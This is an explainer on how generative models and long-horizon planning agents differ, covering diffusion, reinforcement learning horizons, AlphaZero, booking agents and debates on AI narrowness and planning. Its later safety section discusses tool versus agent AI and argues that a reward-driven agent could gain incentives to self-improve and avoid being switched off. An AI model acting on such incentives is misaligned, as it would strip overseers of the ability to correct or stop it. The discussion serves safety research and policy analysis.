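# Generative AI models and long-horizon planning agents: what each can and cannot do

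## How generative models and planning agents work

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images, video or other data resembling the data they learned from. Most people use them through chatbots and image programs, where the user types a prompt and the system returns an output and stops. Long-horizon planning agents choose actions over many steps to achieve a goal, and they choose early actions for effects that come much later. Examples include a chess program and a program that books a journey and keeps rebooking until the traveller arrives.

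There are three common views of how generative models relate to planning agents. The first is that generative models are narrow tools that do one kind of job. The second is that planning agents are a different kind of system altogether. The third is that a developer can turn a generative model into a planning agent by training it further and adding software that lets it act. Which view is right depends partly on what the systems do when they run.

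### How a language model writes

A language model is a generative model of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and this time "the" has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

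The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". *Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this formula follows from repeatedly applying an identity of probability theory, so it gives the exact probability of a whole text. The neural network introduces approximation because it has to estimate each factor. The units x are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while a twelve-word German title in Jurafsky and Martin's book takes 27.

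Training runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives the objective as a sum of log-probabilities, one for each position. Under this objective, the network's input during training is always the true preceding text, even where the network would have predicted a different token. When it generates text, its input includes the tokens it has already produced, along with any mistakes in them. The program can sample each token, as in the example above, or always take the most likely one.

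A model that predicts text can answer questions because answers are probable continuations of questions, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. If the text so far is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by a marker for the answer, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely to come after it. Developers use instruction tuning to strengthen this tendency to answer, training the model further on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with suitable responses.

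### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most systems that turn text into images use diffusion (*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models*, 2026). A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once and improves it in repeated passes. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that this could produce high-quality images, which to their knowledge nobody had demonstrated before.

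Their training procedure begins by spoiling pictures. Take a photograph x₀, add a little random noise to every pixel, then a little more, and go on for 1,000 steps. The noise adds up in a simple way, so a program can jump straight to any step t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is the random noise, and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. On the schedule Ho and colleagues used, less than 1% of the photograph's original strength remains at step 1,000. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and this estimate.

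Generation runs in the other direction. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this until the last step. The result is a picture that resembles the training data. Ho and colleagues' models took no text prompt. One of them produced pictures of churches because its training set consisted of churches.

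In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues added a general way to steer the process. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network then let each region of the picture draw on the vectors most relevant to it, so the same grey static leads to different noise estimates under different prompts. Rombach and colleagues also reduced the computation needed. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, first shrinks the picture. The denoising network works on this smaller version, and the autoencoder's decoder expands the result in a single pass.

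In practice the prompt often needs a stronger hold on the picture than this gives it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to work both with and without the condition, by blanking the condition in a random share of the training examples. At each step of generation the program runs the network both ways and combines the two estimates:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate with prompt) − w × (estimate without prompt)

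When w is 0, the formula gives the ordinary prompted estimate. A larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect on the estimate. Individual pictures then look better and match the condition more closely, but they vary less. Ho and Salimans used a class label, such as a breed of dog, as the condition, but the formula is the same for a sentence.

Generative models usually produce text by predicting tokens one after another and images by diffusion, but this is a convention. Some image models, including the first DALL-E, predict visual tokens one after another, and *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that generate text by diffusion. A thousand denoising passes, or the thousand tokens of an essay, are stages in computing one output, though they can look like a long chain of decisions. No stage has to take into account anything that happened outside the program since the previous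 stage.

### What an agent is

The standard description of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes actions more likely when they led to higher reward. At each step the agent is in a state s, which might be a position on a chessboard or the contents of a browser window, and takes an action a. The environment responds with a new state s′ and a number r, the reward. The agent then observes the new state and acts again. The agent chooses its actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment's response is described by p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of each new state and reward given the current state and action.

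A language model fits this scheme if one treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which is why developers can apply reinforcement learning to it. In ordinary writing, though, the environment only adds each token to the text.

An agent in this theory tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

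The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Changing γ can reverse an agent's decision even when the rewards stay the same. In a toy example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right-hand branch of a fork in the road gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². That is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, where the 50 is heavily discounted, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9, where the loss counts almost in full. The agent takes the right-hand branch only at intermediate values of γ.

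A rough measure of how far ahead such an agent looks is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which *POMRL* (2022) uses as its "effective planning horizon". The horizon is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) therefore describes the agent as neglecting rewards *far* beyond the horizon. This horizon is measured in steps, so it is not comparable with the "time horizon" that evaluators report for AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

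Planning further ahead does not always lead to better decisions. An agent that plans with a model of its environment usually has to estimate that model from data, and errors in the model do more harm the further ahead the agent plans. *POMRL* finds that with little data, the best discount factor for planning can be lower than the one used to evaluate the agent, which means planning over a shorter horizon. The best discount factor rises as the data improve.

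### Planning by search: AlphaZero

Chess avoids this difficulty because the rules determine exactly what follows from every move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a clear case of a long-horizon planner, and described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

The program's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs many simulated continuations from the current position rather than simply playing the move with the highest p. At every branching point, a simulation favours moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that have a high p, and that have led to positions with a high v. The program then chooses its move based on how often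 the simulations visited each one.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, explains how the network keeps this search manageable. The move probabilities limit the search's breadth because the program spends little time on moves that look bad, and the value estimate limits its depth because the program can judge a position without playing the game out. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it played against, examined 70 million.

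AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The only score came at the end of each game: −1, 0 or +1. Training then minimised

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large parameters, where z is the final score and πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a. The first term makes v a better forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's immediate guesses towards what the search found by working through the consequences, so that the next search starts from better guesses. There is no discount factor here: a position from the opening has the same target z as a position one move from mate. The horizon is the whole game.

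AlphaZero was ahead of the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. It also beat Elmo, a leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), losing eight of 100 games. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

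The move probabilities p have the same form as a language model's next-token probabilities, and a program could play chess by sampling from p, much as a language model writes. With search, the program also calculates where each candidate move leads before committing to one.

### One trip, two jobs

Planning a holiday shows the difference. Suppose a user gives a language model dates, a budget and a list of tastes, and asks for an itinerary. The model writes a day-by-day schedule and stops. The schedule may be excellent, but it may also include a hotel that closed last year, which the traveller would have to discover.

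Researchers have made this job harder, but the product is still a document. For each of the 1,225 travel requests in *TravelPlanner* (2024), a system has to look up information with tools and then produce a plan that satisfies a list of constraints. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the job as finding any itinerary X that passes every applicable check, such as those on budget, timing, location and the traveller's needs.

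Suppose an agent has to book the trip and see it through. It buys the flights and reserves the rooms, but the airline cancels the outbound flight on the morning of departure, and the itinerary no longer works. To recover, the agent needs several things that writing an itinerary doesn't require.

A planning agent needs feedback. *GRADUS* (2026) describes a series of airline-booking tasks of increasing difficulty. In one, the agent has to upgrade a reservation before it can cancel it. It then has to look for a replacement, and it can learn only by searching that the flight the customer wants has too few seats. In a harder task, the customer wants to cancel every reservation but one. The agent has to find out as it works which reservations it can cancel immediately, which one it must upgrade first, and which one it can't cancel because the customer has already flown part of it.

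A travel-planning agent needs to remember what it has done and what the traveller wanted. *Trip+* (2026) tests this with 153 conversations, containing 570 user turns, in which requests develop and circumstances change. Agents often lost track of what the traveller had wanted in earlier turns. They also produced plans that were feasible but suited the traveller badly, which a test of feasibility alone would have missed.

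A planning agent needs a way to correct a plan while keeping most of it intact. Yuan and colleagues compared three methods on 500 itineraries that had each lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. A repair existed for 375 of them. The first method used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a formal constraint solver to build a new itinerary from scratch. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model, it handled 97.0% of the cases correctly. The second, a classical repair program with no language model, handled 96.8%, one case fewer. But the solver's successful repairs kept only about 65% of the original arrangements, while the classical program's kept about 93%. Keeping more of them matters if, for example, the traveller has already told friends which hotel to meet at. In the third method, a language model edited the itinerary directly. It kept about 92% of the arrangements,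 but its overall success rate ranged from 67.0% to 88.6% depending on the model.

The agent also needs a test of completion to tell whether it has finished, should keep trying or should report that the job is impossible. Yuan and colleagues treat these as separate outcomes and point out that failing to find a repair does not prove that none exists. The solver method correctly recognised all 125 impossible cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 85 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

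These experiments are easier than a real journey in some ways. All the disruptions in a case arrive at once, the traveller has not set out, and the systems don't make any bookings. An agent making real bookings might pay a cancellation fee and then lose the replacement flight as well. AlphaZero can try a line of play in simulation and abandon it without consequences, while a booking agent often learns what an action does only by taking it, and cannot always undo it.

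When an agent contains a language model, much of this equipment sits in the harness, the software around the model. The model still predicts tokens, but the harness passes some of them to a booking system, where they can trigger payments. The harness also returns the system's reply to the model as new text, stores notes and starts the model again.

### Three properties that everyday talk runs together

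TechTarget's *Agentic AI vs. generative AI*, an explainer for business readers, summarizes the usual contrast: "Generative AI creates content, while agentic AI executes tasks." This is a fair first approximation, but it mixes up at least three properties that vary separately.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses "generality" to describe breadth of subject matter, meaning the ability to work across different roles, contexts and tasks. It measures generality on a separate scale from the complexity of an agent's goals, but the two are hard to keep apart. The paper places a definition of agents that can plan and act over multiple iterations at the middle of its generality scale, though that definition has more to do with planning horizon than with breadth.

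Systems also differ in their ability to act. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses the term "directness of impact" for how far a system affects the world without a human in between. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

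The remaining one is length of horizon, which the 2023 paper lists separately as "long-term planning". A system can act directly without planning. Examples include a thermostat and TechTarget's category of "reactive" agents, which respond to data by predefined rules.

| System | Subject matter | How it affects the world | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model answering one prompt | Almost anything in text | Through a reader | One output |
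| Text-to-image diffusion model | Almost any scene | Through a viewer | One output |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Directly | The present reading |
| AlphaZero trained on chess | Chess | Directly, on the board | A whole game |
| Agent that books and rebooks a trip | Travel | Directly, with the traveller's money | Until the traveller is home |

A language model covers far more subjects than AlphaZero but has a far shorter horizon when it answers a single prompt, so calling generators "narrow" is unclear without saying whether this refers to subjects or horizon. The labels also don't fit particular products well. Jurafsky and Martin note that people now use "language model" for an agent that converses and acts in the world, as well as for the next-word predictor inside it. The same network can write an itinerary and, with a harness and a credit card, book the trip.

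## The case that generative models are narrow

People who call generative models narrow can mean at least four things. The first is that a model makes only one kind of output, as with an image model that can draw a boarding pass but can't book the flight. The second is that a model's competence may be uneven, as when a chatbot writes a good essay and then gets a sum wrong. The third is that a model does well only on tasks that resemble its training data. The fourth is that a model can't learn from acting, so it doesn't get better at booking flights with practice.

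A system can be narrow in the tasks it handles without being narrow in how it learns, and vice versa. AlphaZero learned by acting, but each trained network played only one game. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but may learn nothing lasting from the conversation.

### Image generators and chatbots in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by breadth and performance on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The upper performance levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people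 fluent in English.

| Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | None yet |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Imagen, DALL-E 2, Grammarly | None yet |
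| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The label "narrow" suits image generators such as Imagen and DALL-E 2, which were expert at turning text into pictures and did only that. It suits text generators less well, which is why Morris and colleagues list them in two places. The group judged that in September 2023 the leading language models were competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Because a general rating depends on performance across most tasks, the group rated the chatbots as broad but weak.

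Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that these chatbots were already AGI because of the range of things they could do. Morris and colleagues agreed that the chatbots were broad but replied that breadth isn't enough if the system is often wrong.

Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate because there was no standard set of tests to settle them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, still describes a lack of empirical grounding and proposes testing systems against a list of human cognitive abilities. Under the 2023 scheme, a language model would stop being narrow or weak once it matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. An image generator would have to do well at tasks other than making images to stop being narrow.

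### Skill that training data can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that comparing skills is the wrong way to measure intelligence. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. In his view, the same inference fails for machines, because developers can give them as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. A machine's high skill at a task then shows mainly that its developers worked hard on that task.

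Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has already met, the knowledge it started with (its "priors") and how much experience it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

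He was writing three years before ChatGPT, but the argument applies directly to language models. Their training text contains many essays, so a good essay from one of them is weak evidence about how it would handle a kind of task the text didn't cover.

Chollet accepts that task-specific skill is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified. It is inadequate when the system has to handle situations its creator didn't plan for, such as when a booking agent has to respond to an airline cancelling a flight.

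Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test for this ability. Its puzzles rely on prior knowledge meant to be close to what people are born with. Solving new puzzles of this kind would be evidence against narrowness if the system needed about as few examples as a person does. A high score alone would be weaker evidence because, by Chollet's reasoning, a developer might have achieved it by training the system on large numbers of similar puzzles.

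*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition's benchmark is tied so closely to one class of puzzle that it may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. The definition also does not fully capture planning because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, it does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. A model could learn new puzzles very efficiently and still do nothing until someone prompted it.

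### Retrieval instead of planning

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model generates a probable continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text. Kambhampati thinks this explains both its inventiveness and its mistakes.

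Kambhampati distinguishes knowing about plans from making one. A model may know that a wedding needs a hall, a caterer and a band. But a plan that someone can carry out must also make the steps fit together, so that the deposit on the hall doesn't use up the money for the caterer. He argues that many papers reporting planning ability tested only this general knowledge, or used tasks in which the steps hardly interfere with one another.

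His main evidence comes from tests that change the names in a problem but not its logic. In Blocks World, a standard test in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, GPT-4's success rate fell from about 34% to about 4% when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names. Such a change does not affect conventional planning programs. If GPT-4 had been working out the consequences of each move, the names should have mattered little.

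Kambhampati also anticipates two replies. Developers could train a model further on planning problems and their solutions, but he regards this as giving it more plans to retrieve from memory. They could also have the model criticise and revise its own plans, but in his group's experiments this made results worse, because the model rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. A human who keeps prompting the model until it gets the answer right may be unknowingly supplying judgement the model lacks.

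*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument from computing time. A language model takes the same time to produce its next token whether the question is easy or extremely hard, so it can't be searching for the answer within that step. This is persuasive when the model answers yes or no immediately, but less so when it first writes thousands of tokens of working, because it can then use more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did little for planning, but they tested models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

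They don't conclude that language models are useless for planning. Their LLM-Modulo design uses the model to propose plans and other programs to check them:

1. The user describes the problem, and the language model helps fill in missing details. For each new subject area, a human expert also works with the model to write down what each action requires and what it changes.
2. The language model proposes a complete plan.
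3. Translators, which may themselves be language models, put the plan into the format that each checker needs.
4. "Hard" critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether it respects the budget and whether each action is possible when its turn comes. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and a language model can fill this role.
5. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

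The criticism can be a bare "try again", a list of everything wrong, or a suggested replacement for part of the plan. Any plan the critics accept is correct as far as their description of the world is correct. The design doesn't guarantee that they will accept a plan, since they can only choose from what the language model proposes.

With an automatic plan checker as critic, the model's success rate reached 82% in Blocks World within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, a test about delivering packages. In the version of Blocks World with misleading names, it reached about 10%, because the model seldom proposed anything close to a working plan. Kambhampati and colleagues also tried the design on TravelPlanner with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best earlier method with that model had succeeded on 0.7% of requests, and ten rounds of criticism raised this about sixfold, to roughly 4%.

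The renaming test could provide clear evidence against Kambhampati's view. If a language model with no outside checker solved renamed problems about as often as the originals, including problems longer than any it had trained on, it would be very hard to argue that the model was retrieving plans. The same would be true if a model could reliably tell its own correct plans from its incorrect ones. His reply about further training is harder to test. If every success after training counts as retrieval, no score could be evidence that a model plans, so a test has to use problems that memory wouldn't help solve.

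Kambhampati and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents, and say that enthusiasts confuse "acting" with "planning". A model with a harness can call a booking service, but that doesn't ensure that a series of calls will get the traveller home.

### Crediting the tools

By 2026 many language models worked with the kind of tools Kambhampati had recommended, and their results had improved a great deal. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a chart on which Anthropic's model Mythos had a time horizon of about 16 hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance was likely due to symbolic tools, which follow explicit rules, rather than to larger models. He gives code interpreters, verification and harnesses as examples.

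If he is right, progress should be fastest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Marcus points out that METR's chart covers only software tasks and requires success only half the time. When the chart requires 80% success, the tasks are much shorter. He doubts that Mythos could do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. For example, he thinks it might fail to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

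Marcus says "likely", and he doesn't report an experiment that separates the model's contribution from that of the tools. Such an experiment could test an old and a new model, each with and without the same new harness. Marcus would be wrong about where the gains came from if the new model kept most of its lead without the tools, and right if the old model nearly caught up once it had the new harness. The result might fall in between, since a better model may also make better use of the same tools.

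Marcus made one prediction that is easier to check. He expected Mythos to score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI system can complete. A much higher score would count against his view that the gains are mostly confined to software.

His explanation also limits what "narrow" can mean. A language model that needs a code interpreter to get reliable answers may be narrow on its own, but customers use the two together, and the combination can do things that neither can do alone.

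### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, doesn't think that tools will be enough. He has said that language models are becoming very good at writing code and will be useful in many fields, but he told *Wired* that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (reprinted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He still held this view in July 2026, when *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun also argues that a language model's errors compound as its output gets longer. But he objects mainly to what the models lack, and he has described in some detail what he would build instead.

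LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do, and how they could learn to reason and plan. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets out his answer, a system of six modules. If the system were driving towards a bend on a snowy road, for example, the perception module would estimate the current state, including the car's speed and the snow. The actor would propose a sequence of actions, such as braking gently and then turning. The world model would predict the resulting states, which might include a skid.

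The cost module then turns the predicted states into a single number that measures how bad they are. It combines an intrinsic cost, which is fixed in advance and scores immediate harm such as damage to the car, with a critic that learns to estimate later harm. The actor adjusts its proposed actions to lower this number, carries out only the first action, and begins again from the new state. The two remaining modules are a short-term memory for states and costs, and a configurator that prepares the other modules for the task.

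LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in any action would change the final cost. It can then improve the whole sequence of actions a little at a time instead of trying sequences at random. Unlike AlphaZero, which planned with the rules of chess it was given, LeCun's system would have to learn the rules of its world, largely by watching.

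A world model that predicted every detail would waste most of its computation. A driver, for example, needs to predict the other cars but not the leaves on roadside trees. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts observations into compact representations and predicts the next representation instead of the next image. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a robot planner built this way, V-JEPA 2-AC, needs about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

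LeCun also proposed stacking several JEPAs to plan at different levels of detail. Someone making crêpes can predict that they will fetch the flour, milk and eggs and then mix them, but can't predict the exact path of their hands a minute ahead. The upper level would therefore plan the recipe, and each step would become a goal for the level below.

In October 2026 LeCun and colleagues reported a working version. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained a stack of world models in which one step at each level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level looks for the actions that minimise

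‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the representation of the state it predicts at the end of the plan and g is the representation of the goal. The first state on its planned route becomes the target for the next level down, and the bottom level chooses the actual movements. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computation for planning. The upper levels had kept the robot's position and discarded the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

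More levels didn't always help. Adding a fourth lowered the maze result to about 63%, and three levels did badly on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train them well. The success rates all come from simulations with a fixed camera and background. Using recordings of real robots, Zhang and colleagues tested the quality of the plans but not whether a robot could carry them out.

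These results show that LeCun's design can plan over longer stretches than a single-level version of itself. They don't show that language models can't do the same, because Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA only with other world models. "Human-level intelligence" is also too vague for any one experiment to refute LeCun's claim. A fairer test would put language models and world models in an unfamiliar physical setting and compare how well they predict the results of their actions. LeCun would be wrong if systems built on language models did this as well as world models trained on video and interaction, or if the world models failed to progress beyond simple mazes and blocks.

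LeCun also objects that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*" (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*). A toddler with a new toy can choose to watch another child use it, try it out, or switch between the two. AI models depend on engineers to collect the data, decide the order of training and build a new model when the old one no longer fits its surroundings. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that learns both by observing and by acting, with a controller that decides when to do which. They acknowledge that learning by acting often takes a very large number of attempts, even for a simple task.

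Whether deployed models learn anything depends on what counts as learning. Their parameters usually stay fixed, but a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted in favour of calling chatbots general. A harness can also save notes for the next session. The strongest evidence against Dupoux and colleagues would be a booking agent that steadily improved at handling a new airline's rules over months of work, without being retrained, and kept the improvement when it moved on to another airline.

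## The case that planning agents are a different kind of system

Two programs could produce the same itinerary for different reasons. One might write it because it resembles itineraries in its training data, and the other because it has calculated that these flights and hotels will get the traveller home. Some researchers think this difference matters more than how many subjects either program can handle, so they classify systems by what their training or programming optimises. This puts AlphaZero in the same category as a general-purpose booking agent, because both choose actions based on their predicted results. A language model that can discuss almost anything is in a different category, as long as its training has rewarded only accurate prediction.

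Many who take this view worry about people losing control of AI. They expect the danger to come from systems that pursue outcomes, so they want to know whether a very capable AI has to pursue outcomes.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this distinction in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

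Karnofsky reduced the distinction between tools and agents to a pair of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data they have. A tool then displays A, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out A. The tool isn't instructed to raise P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but that would be an ordinary error. He thought people should expect a future general AI to work as a tool too, since practically all software at the time could.

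One objection was that a tool may need more data, and collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool can recommend what data to collect and leave the decision to people, who can stop requiring particular approvals once experience shows they aren't needed. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would probably ignore theories of safe AI too, so the remedy was security against such people.

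His readers were less sure that the distinction would hold. One imagined a tool that displays a plan for peace on earth and waits for someone to press Enter, which wipes out humanity. Others pointed out that people already let trading programs and autopilots act on their own because these systems are fast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, classed Karnofsky's tool as a kind of "planning Oracle". A tool that works out how a company could dominate its market in 20 years has already searched for the plan that scores highest, whatever that plan involves. If the managers follow it to the letter, the result is much the same as if an agent had carried it out. Displaying the plan instead of carrying it out gives someone a chance to refuse, but that protects people only as far as they understand the plan.

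### Predictors as simulators

Language models don't fit Karnofsky's scheme well, because predicting the next token doesn't involve calculating a best action. Starting in 2022, some writers on AI safety described them as simulators. On this account, a language model has learned something like laws for how text continues. These laws don't favour any particular outcome, just as the laws of physics don't favour orbiting planets over falling apples. The prompt determines what they produce, which might be a weather report or a scene in which a smuggler plans how to cross a border.

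When a language model continues a story about a smuggler, the smuggler has a goal, but the model would just as readily write the part of the guard who catches him. If the story seems to be heading for a failed crossing, a model that predicts well will write the failure. A model trained only to predict can therefore imitate agents with opposite goals, or competent and incompetent ones, without adopting their aims.

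The difference between language models and planning agents comes from their training objectives. Training scores a language model on how well it predicts text that people have already written. Its predictions don't change that text, so it can improve its score only by predicting better. Reinforcement learning scores an agent on its discounted rewards, which depend partly on the agent's own actions. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens any behaviour that changes the world in the rewarded direction.

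An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reason to steer conversations towards predictable text, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Next-token training on a fixed body of text rewards none of these behaviours. But this argument is about incentives, and it doesn't rule out such tendencies arising by accident.

It also applies only to the first stage of training. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that chatbots were an "unholy hybrid". Developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, using people's ratings as the reward, but most of their ability still came from imitating human text. The balance was already shifting toward reinforcement learning. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, published in June 2025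 when the non-profit LawZero launched, developers were rewarding models for sequences of actions that solved mathematics or coding problems.

### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, defines long-term planning agents in terms a legislator could use. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement-learning agent with a long horizon.

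The definition does not require breadth, so AlphaZero meets it if a whole chess game counts as a long horizon, even though its plans cover only the game. The definition also does not require the algorithm to carry out its plans. Read literally, it covers Karnofsky's tool whenever the quantity P lies far in the future. It excludes a language model that has only learned to predict text, even if the text is an excellent plan, because the algorithm does not select plans by whether they work.

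The word "designed" leaves some cases unclear, such as a text predictor that was later trained with rewards for finishing long tasks. Cohen accepts that a law based on the definition would cover some harmless systems. He thinks some long-term planning agents could be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those and avoid the others.

### Why the horizon matters

*Agent Design Space*, a section of an online AI textbook, calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic". Most agents look further ahead than that, but not indefinitely, and a small change in how far they look can produce very different behaviour.

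Suppose option A pays 1 at every step for ever. Option B pays nothing for 50 steps and 2 at every step afterwards. With discount factor γ, their values are

A = 1 / (1 − γ)  and  B = 2γ⁵⁰ / (1 − γ)

B is better when γ⁵⁰ is greater than one half, which means when γ is above about 0.986.

| Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3 | A |
| 0.98 | 50 | 36 | A |
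| 0.99 | 100 | 121 | B |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,902 | B |

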